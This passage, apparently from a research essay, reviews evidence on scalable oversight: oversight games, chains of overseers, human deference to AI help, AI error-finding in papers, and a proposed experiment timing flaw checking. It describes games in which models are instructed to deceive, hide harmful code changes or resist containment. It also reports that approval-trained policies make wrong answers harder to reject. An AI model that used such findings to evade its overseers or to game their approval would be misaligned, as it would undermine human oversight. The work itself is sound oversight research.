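Each model gets two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that each rating, plotted against general ability, follows a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end. At the low end, a player is too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess, and a little more ability doesn't help. At the high end, the player already plays perfectly, as a very capable player would at tic-tac-toe, so more ability doesn't help either. In between, the rating rises by a fixed amount for each point of general ability. The models' results in a simple counting game roughly fitted this shape.

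If the opponent reaches the upper flat stretch, becoming more capable no longer makes it harder to oversee. If the evaluator is on the lower flat stretch, small improvements in its ability don't help.

Engels and colleagues tested four games. In Mafia, a party game, five players try to identify the sixth, who is secretly against them. In debate, the overseer judges without seeing the source text. In the code game, one model hides a harmful change in a program and the overseer tries to notice it. The last is a role-played exercise in containing an AI, with another model as narrator.

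### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger system in stages. It checks a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculate how many stages give the best chance of success.

Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that an overseer has a 600-point lead in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and that both players' game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. In a single contest, the first overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. If the first overseer instead oversees a system halfway up, and that system, once trusted, oversees the final one, each overseer faces an opponent only 500 points more capable and has a 100-point lead. Each overseer then has a 64% chance of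 winning, and both win 41% of the time.

| Number of stages | Overseer's lead in each contest | Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 550 | 96% | 44% |

Adding stages helps at first because each contest becomes easier, but eventually it hurts because every stage is another chance to fail. If the game favors the opponent at equal ability, a single stage seems to be best.

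The results for the real games are less encouraging. This table shows the chance of success with the best number of stages when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
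| Hidden code changes | Hardly rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Containment exercise | Rises | Mostly stays flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. More hopefully, stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. If that holds, the judge's skill matters more than the size of the gap. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of debate questions.

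In the code game, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their changes worked. Among changes that worked, overseers caught those from stronger models about as often as those from weaker models. The hidden changes were also simpler than real attacks, and people would often have found them obvious.

The success rates are extrapolations, because the 14 models in the experiments spanned only 274 points of general ability. Engels and colleagues also instructed models to deceive, and they treated the stages of a chain as independent.

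The analysis also omits how much effort each check takes. A rating gives the chance that an overseer wins with the effort the rules allow, which in the code game was five separate verdicts and a majority vote. It doesn't show how much more an overseer would catch with ten times the effort.

Suppose, as a rough model, that an overseer can repeat its search for a hidden flaw, with the same independent chance of success each time. At 9% per search, it would need about 24 searches to catch 90% of flaws. At 1%, it would need about 230. Search time would therefore rise about tenfold for every 400 points added to the opponent's lead in the game. This estimate is probably optimistic, because an overseer that overlooks a flaw once will often overlook it again.

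Engels and colleagues also choose the number of stages only to maximize the chance of success, without counting the work of examining another AI system at each stage. In the invented example, a developer might reasonably prefer two stages to five if each stage took a year.

### Whether stronger models make subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. When they compared how well checkers caught wrong solutions, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so that the strong models' mistakes didn't come from harder problems than the weak models' mistakes.

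Mistakes by stronger models were much harder to catch. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that weak models tended to contradict themselves. Strong models would make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

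If checking is a steady search, catching 17% of mistakes instead of 68% in the same time means that κ is about six times as long. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which partly compensates. But the checker misses 83% of the stronger model's mistakes and 32% of the weaker one's, so the weaker model would have to make 2.6 times as many mistakes for both to leave the same share of outputs with an undetected flaw.

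Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a better checker could compensate. On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Better checkers helped most with weak or mid-level models' solutions to problems of medium difficulty. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI checkers can keep up with stronger models, and the checkers did badly. However, the checkers only read the solutions and reasoned about them, without running code or looking anything up, and the models were well behind today's.

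Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check that needs far fewer resources. A second model reads the first model's answer, and software records how improbable each word is according to the second model. A very improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. The gap in this experiment was how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked, whereas the rest of the debate concerns models that are more capable than their checkers.

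On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the size of the gap didn't affect how well the signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Two models of similar size from different companies often gave the best results, probably because they had learned different things and made different mistakes. A stronger checker did better on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices, because a wrong fact, such as a date, is surprising only to a checker that has learned the right one.

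These results show that a useful checker needn't always be much stronger than the policy. Gorbett and Jana didn't test any weaker checkers, so the results don't show whether one can be useful. In one pairing where the two models were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, the signal did worse than chance, which suggests that it may fail once the policy is stronger than the checker.

### People judging with AI help

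Debate is one way for people to leave the search to AI and keep the final judgment. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. People answered correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate between two models that had seen the text. Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier trials and concluded that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

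Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a realistic task, checking whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers tested nine ways of helping people check those.

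Showing people web pages and quotations that the AI had found raised their accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't raise accuracy further. The additions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the debate version, seeing one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored them. The two sides couldn't answer each other, so this was a weaker test than the debates Irving and colleagues proposed.

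Accepting the AI's verdicts where it was confident and leaving the rest to raters assisted by evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, better than either alone. But once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

A larger experiment points to the same danger. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the AI, but often on different items. On the questions Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% when Sonnet offered them three possible answers with reasons. When Gemini instead helped by splitting the question into parts, accuracy on the questions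 Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

With the AI's help, people did better on the questions it got right but caught fewer of its mistakes, even though catching them was their job. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, and a developer who measured only that would miss the loss. Judgments of unsafe plans also got worse, from 89.7% correct without help to 81.2% and 84.9% with it. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the drop.

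People also spent longer on some of the tasks without reliably becoming more accurate. The formula for checking cost assumes that people always find more flaws when they spend more time, but reading a persuasive wrong answer for longer may not reveal any more.

People seem to defer to AI even when it is unsure. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies this as a basic difficulty for scalable oversight, because judges who have already seen an answer from a usually correct AI are hard to help.

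The form of AI help can make a large difference. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people decided which law a piece of online content broke, sometimes with help from an AI that had picked the wrong law. Those who got "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, had about 11 times the odds of choosing the right law as those who saw a conventional recommendation with an explanation, though the plausible range was 4 to 28 times. Like the finding about web pages and quotations, this suggests that evaluators should ask AI for evidence and make the decision themselves. Nobody has tested whether this advantage persists as the AI becomes more capable.

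### AI detection of errors in scientific papers

Research papers with known errors can be used to test how well AI finds flaws in long, technical work. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that current AI detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. The abstract names no benchmark, but the figure matches a result in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025). That study tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had admitted and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors.

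That figure is out of date, and even at the time it combined very different results for different types of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) later tested a review system called PAT on part of the same benchmark, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. One pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. PAT, which divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones and then combines the reports, found 89.7%. These scores aren't comparable with 21.1%, because the errors were the kind AI finds most easily and the grading was more lenient.

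Two studies from November 2026 planted errors in papers instead. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, ranging from slightly wrong numbers to contradictions between the abstract and the results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information.

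| Test | Errors | Best single model | Best system or combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, many fields | 91 real | 21% | Not tested |
| Jayaram and colleagues, equations and proofs | 29 real | 55% | 90% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 61% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 77% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | 93% |

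The choice of model matters a lot. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that one multi-step reviewer found a larger share of errors than a single prompt did, by 10 to 18 percentage points in claims, reasoning and experiments but by hardly anything in formulas. All these tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so the strongest current models may well do better.

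An evaluator also has to read what the AI flags. Only 6.1% of o3's reports, about one in 16, matched a known error. If judging a report takes ten minutes (an invented figure), the evaluator spends 2.7 hours for each real error found. That probably overstates the time needed, because Son and colleagues counted every report outside their list as false. They listed about one error per paper, whereas a GPT-5-based checker in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper. Experts reviewed 316 of that checker's reports and judged 83.2% correct. At that rate, and still assuming ten minutes per report, each real error takes 12 minutes to confirm.

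The computation costs little. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for 30 cents and caught planted errors for about 4 cents each. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, charged about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per planted error caught. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At ten minutes per comment, an expert would need more than eight hours to read the comments on one paper. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments were right, and the systems that caught more planted errors generally made more comments.

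AI help therefore replaces much of the search for errors with checking reported ones. This saves time if most reports are correct or easy to dismiss. Authors who used PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences were mostly enthusiastic, and more than a third of survey respondents at one conference said it had found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix. But only 65% of respondents at that conference, and 56% at the other, thought its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

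None of these tests varied how capable the author was. People wrote the papers, and the planted errors came from people or from models similar to the ones being tested. The tests show that AI is getting better at finding a fairly constant kind of mistake, but Zhou and colleagues found that mistakes get harder to detect as the author becomes more capable.

### Shared blind spots

Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that an AI checker may share the policy's blind spots, and there is evidence for this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for how accurate each one is. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

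Shi and colleagues' data raise the same concern. The correlation between two AI models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a person's and an AI's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. If someone could always choose the right answer when either member of a pair gave it, a person paired with an AI would be right 78–79% of the time, compared with 75% for the two AIs. The person helps here mainly by making different mistakes from the AI, and AI help that makes people agree with the AI removes that advantage.

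Litvak's results suggest how much combining different models can help. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. If the nine versions on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, they would together have missed about one in 2,000, but they missed nine in 100. Some of this overlap arises because certain errors are hard for any reader, so it doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Either way, an evaluator who relies on them will miss the errors they all miss.

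Adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93, and the remaining seven errors were all omissions. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are flawed and all the available checkers miss the same 7% of those flaws. Then 0.7% of outputs will stay flawed however many of these checkers are used, which meets a 1% standard but not a 0.1% standard.

Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion can help get around shared blind spots. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the same instructions in two setups, one with only the paper and one that could also run code and look things up. On the astrophysics papers, the second setup caught 91% of numerical errors, compared with 79% for the first, and 71% of mathematical errors, compared with 55%. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers found 47% of citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. That advantage disappeared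 on the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

Tools help most when there is something to recompute or look up. In one of Litvak's papers, no system flagged the deletion of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and published only the ones that worked.

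## Experiments that could show how checking cost grows

Zhou and colleagues compared the mistakes of weak and strong models but didn't vary how long the checkers searched. OpenAI timed GDPval's graders but didn't count the flaws they missed. An experiment that could decide between the three views has to vary search time and count missed flaws. It would measure the evaluator hours needed to bring the missed-flaw rate down to a fixed level, such as 1%, for increasingly capable models, and plot those hours against the capability gap between model and evaluator.

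### The curves to look for

Researchers could measure the capability gap in Elo points, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* does, or by the length of task a policy can handle. They could then plot checking time against the gap, with each step on both axes a doubling, so that the slope of the line shows how fast checking time grows. A slope of 0 means that checking time never changes. A slope of 1 means that it doubles whenever the length of the work doubles, and a slope above 1 means that it grows proportionally faster than the gap. Different kinds of output, such as long programs, research reports, written proofs and formal specifications, need separate lines.

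If checking cost rises steeply, long and novel work that no machine can check should have a slope above 1, even when evaluators have AI help. A slope well below 1 over several doublings would be evidence against a steep rise, if auditors confirmed that the missed-flaw rate had stayed at 1%.

People who expect checking to stay quick can accept that checking time rises steeply with the length of the work for unaided evaluators, but it should barely rise for evaluators with AI help. They would be wrong if checking time for aided evaluators grew as fast as the length of the work. They would also be wrong if evaluators needed more and more time to confirm a flaw after someone had pointed it out, which researchers can time separately.

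If machine checking shifts experts' work to specifications, the hours they spend per proof should depend on how many new definitions the statement contains, not on the proof's length or author. If experts needed more time per definition when a stronger policy wrote the definitions, that would be evidence against this view.

Stronger policies could take more effort to check both because they take on longer work and because they may make subtler mistakes. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give weak and strong policies the same tasks, and also give the strong ones longer tasks.

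### Sandwiching

Researchers can already study what happens when a model is more capable than its evaluators, in subjects where other people know the answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge only the final result. Anthropic gives the example of people with no medical training trying to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. If a method keeps satisfying the experts, researchers have some reason to trust it where no experts exist.

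Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with a model while answering exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
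| Four people with the model, combining their votes | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the results cover only four people per task because Anthropic left out one participant in each group of five who did better unaided than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which people supervising a superhuman system couldn't do. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 19% of the exam answers and 12% of the story answers were wrong.

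In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should become less useful as models improve.

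They then ran their own test with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine or the invented language Lojban. People could get help from a model that was right on three of the four questions. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

The model's first answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person. People answered 72 of those correctly, but only 40 by catching the model in a contradiction or piecing the answer together from its replies. They spent about seven minutes per question. If people questioning a model find its mistakes at a constant rate, finding 21% of them in seven minutes implies a search time κ of about half an hour, which is long for a question with two possible answers. But in a second study by the same team, people who researched a model's answers online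 became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong, so the rate may not be constant.

Both teams measured accuracy after a certain amount of effort. To show how checking effort grows, researchers would need to measure the effort required to reach a certain accuracy. They could do this by repeating sandwiching with several time limits and several models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who can't fully specify what they want or reliably check the result, and an expert's only role is to judge the final document.

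Sandwiching can't go beyond what some human knows. The widest gap it covers is between a novice and the best expert, and to extend the cost curve further we have to assume that it keeps its shape. The available tasks are also running out as models catch up with skilled people on METR's tests.

### Games that computers play better than anyone

Chess programs play better than any person, and computers have worked out perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Researchers could show players of different ratings a proposed move, ask whether it is a mistake, and vary the time they have to decide. They could also vary the capability gap by weakening the program that proposes the moves. They would check the players' answers against a stronger program or perfect play.

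*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a harder version, in which the player doesn't know whether an adviser wants them to win. Even an honest adviser then has trouble convincing the player, because a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can, and the best moves can look strange to people. For example, expert commentators at first thought the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 was a mistake.

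*Deception Chess* describes a small test of this idea. A player rated about 800–900 took advice from three people, the strongest rated about 1500–1600. Two of them were trying to make him lose, and he knew this but not which two. He beat a computer in about two and a half hours, and found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of them. But he thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. That liar had talked him out of a move by inventing a danger to his queen, though a chess program later showed that the danger was real.

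This is weak evidence that checking is easy, because the organizer arranged only two games, the advisers were far from superhuman, and the computer played badly. The liars had been giving good advice to gain trust, and the game ended before one of them had a chance to do serious damage.

Researchers who judge advice by the result of a game also have to consider whether the player could carry it out, because a player who follows a perfect suggestion and loses may wrongly conclude that it was bad. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the sequences of moves that programs recommend are often too hard for most players to follow. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested advice on 20 club players, designing it for the moves a weaker player is likely to make next. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* studies how tournament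 players weigh possibly better advice against their own judgment.

Chess experiments could show whether flaws get harder to recognize as the author becomes stronger. They are a poor guide to how much work it takes to check a research report, because a chess move is short, the rules never change, and a program's moves aren't meant to persuade.

### Proofs, forecasts and designs

Lean makes it possible to time people checking mathematics beyond their own ability. Researchers could give referees an AI's written proof, hide the machine-checked version, and measure how long the referees take to decide whether the proof is right. A related paper, *Lean Atlas* (2026), describes software that reduces how much of a formal proof project people have to review, but it reports no timings of reviewers and lists experiments with mathematicians as future work.

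The hidden Lean proof can be a misleading answer key, because the written proof may contain a mistake that the Lean version doesn't. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), human evaluators judged AI-assisted written proofs separately from the accompanying code. Among solutions that came with code, the most successful group used symbolic calculation instead of Lean, and only 52% of its written proofs were correct. If researchers assumed that a valid Lean proof meant the written proof was also correct, a referee who found a real gap in the written proof would lose points.

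One way around this is to have the policy try to prove statements that have been disproved in Lean, and keep the attempts it rates as successful. Each of these proofs must contain a mistake, and nobody had to plant it. The method doesn't show where the mistake is, though, so someone still has to check that a referee rejected the proof for a good reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses proofs in which expert referees have located the errors. It treats their lists as complete, so a checker gets no credit for finding an error the referees missed.

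The timings also depend on what counts as checking. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an auditor may reconstruct some arguments and accept others from the literature, so an experiment has to tell the referees which to do.

With forecasts, researchers can learn the right answer by waiting. Evaluators could judge an AI's predictions under different time limits, and researchers could later compare their judgments with what happened. A single outcome is weak evidence, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. If one policy is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 70%, it takes roughly 290 resolved questions from each to detect the difference reliably. Researchers can shorten the wait by using events that have already happened, if they happened after the AI's training data ended and the evaluators haven't heard about them. But questions that resolve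 quickly may be unusually easy to judge.

Researchers find out whether a design, such as one for a new material or machine, works by building and testing it. If they build only the designs that evaluators approve, they won't learn how many good ones the evaluators rejected, so they would have to build some of the rejected designs as well.

### Planted flaws

The easiest way to know where a flaw is located is to plant it. This works in almost any field, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which an AI makes itself. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two using digital circuits described in code. Twelve AI models reviewed the circuits without running them, and a simulation provided the correct answers. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural flaws (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). If the reviewers put the same effort into both,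 the search formula implies that natural flaws took about 40% longer to find.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a similar difference in software that turns questions into database queries. AI judges led the system to withhold 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself. It also withheld more than a third of the unaltered correct answers, so even the 70–90% figure overstates how well it recognized errors.

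If natural flaws always took 40% longer to find than planted ones, experiments with planted flaws would understate checking time but still show the right growth rate. They would get the growth rate wrong if the gap widened as the policy became more capable, which is plausible because stronger models seem to make subtler mistakes while researchers keep planting the same kind.

The evaluator also needs enough information to recognize the flaw. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an AI agent planted nine flaws in each of 47 software design documents. Three of the nine contradicted requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation. A reviewer who sees only the document has little chance of finding those, however long the review takes. The study separately tests reviewers on natural flaws.

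Wen and colleagues showed that rewarding a policy for winning the evaluator's approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to reject. Planted flaws don't reproduce this effect, so an experiment on policies without such training could make checking look too easy. Researchers could also test a copy of each policy trained on its evaluators' ratings.

The choice of field may also bias the result. A machine can quickly determine who won a game, whether a Lean proof is valid and how a simulated circuit behaves. If such work is also easier for people to check, experiments that use it will underestimate how long checking takes in fields like business strategy or research planning. Researchers could test this by comparing checking times across fields where the correct answer becomes known within seconds, weeks or years.

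### A worked design

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer included a small version of the necessary measurement. The reviewer could make up to 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups on briefs that each contained one planted wrong figure, with 25 briefs at each limit. It caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors. The steady-search formula fits these results somewhat better than a straight line and gives a search time of 3.1 lookups. But the fitted curve predicts 62% at three lookups and 95% at nine, although nine lookups cover everything the reviewer could search.

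A larger experiment could use circuits like Mahmud's, with human evaluators and more difficult tasks. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are the ones researchers would follow:

1. Choose three policies and give each one tasks on which about 10% of its circuits are flawed. Suppose these tasks would take a skilled person 2, 8 and 32 hours.
2. Have each policy produce 400 circuits, and run them in a simulator to find the 40 or so with flaws. Add 40 sound circuits from the same policy.
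3. Recruit 12 students, 12 working engineers and 12 specialists in the type of circuit.
4. Give them each circuit and its specification, without the simulator. For the 8-hour tasks, set limits of 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and scale the limits with task length for the others. Each group reviews every circuit once at each limit, but nobody reviews the same circuit twice.
5. Ask evaluators to accept or reject each circuit, and to point out the flaw if they reject it.

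The fifth step prevents an evaluator from scoring well by rejecting everything. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the flaws but rejected 59% of the correct circuits. A flaw should therefore count as found only if the evaluator identifies it, and the results should include the share of sound circuits rejected. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) go further by limiting how many valid solutions a checker may reject. Within that limit, they try to remove as many invalid solutions as possible before expert review.

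If an evaluator finds a share F of the flaws within a limit V, the search formula gives

κ = −V / ln(1 − F).

Suppose the engineers find 25 of the 40 flaws in an hour, so F is 62.5%. Then κ is −60/ln(0.375), or about 61 minutes. This table shows possible results for the 8-hour tasks and the search time each limit implies.

| Evaluators | Found in 15 minutes | Found in 30 minutes | Found in 60 minutes | Found in 120 minutes | Search time implied at each limit, in minutes |
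|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 112, 134, 168, 255 |
| Engineers | 9 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 59, 59, 61, 58 |
| Specialists | 16 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 29, 31, 29, 33 |

The engineers' estimates agree, so steady searching describes their work well. Reducing the share of flawed circuits from 10% to 1% would take an engineer about 2.3 hours per circuit and a specialist about 70 minutes. The students' estimates keep rising, which suggests that students find the obvious flaws and then get stuck. If they could never recognize more than 40% of the flaws, 6% of all circuits would stay flawed, and students could not meet the 1% standard however long they searched.

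Repeating this for the 32-hour tasks gives the slope. If the engineers' search time is still one hour, the slope is 0. If it is four hours, the slope is 1, and if it is eight hours, the slope is 1.5, meaning search time is growing faster than task length. With 40 flaws at each limit, the estimate of κ should be accurate to within about 25%. Across all three lengths, that would give the slope to within roughly 0.12, enough to tell 0.5 from 1.

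This margin is optimistic because every limit reuses the same 40 flawed circuits. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) shows how much repetition can matter. Its result on planted flaws in code disappeared once the analysis accounted for dependence between reviews of the same case, and the 24 results in each arm of a later comparison came from only eight cases.

The simulator can also be wrong. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly flawed circuits worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six made up half of the flaws that the reviewers seemed to have missed, so people would have to check the simulator's results before using them as an answer key.

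The basic experiment needs about 4,700 evaluator hours, or about 130 for each of the 36 people, and the 32-hour tasks account for three-quarters of them. Repeating it with AI help would double the hours and test whether the help flattens the line. The AI helper should always be as capable as the policy, because a fixed helper would necessarily fall behind as the policies became more capable.

Two smaller additions would address weaknesses in the experiment. Half of its circuits are flawed, while only a tenth would be in practice, and people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. Researchers could measure this effect by having engineers spend an hour on each of the 400 circuits from one policy, which would take 400 hours. They could also give the strongest policy the 2-hour tasks to see whether its mistakes are subtler than a weaker policy's on the same work. But if it made mistakes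 on only 2% of them, researchers would need about 2,000 circuits to collect 40 flawed ones.

Researchers could also plant 40 flaws at each task length and compare how long planted and natural flaws take to find. If natural flaws took 40% longer at every length, planted ones could reasonably stand in for them on work that has no simulator. If the difference grew from 40% to 100% and then 200% as tasks got longer, tests using only planted flaws would miss much of the rise in checking time, and a flat curve from such tests would be suspect.
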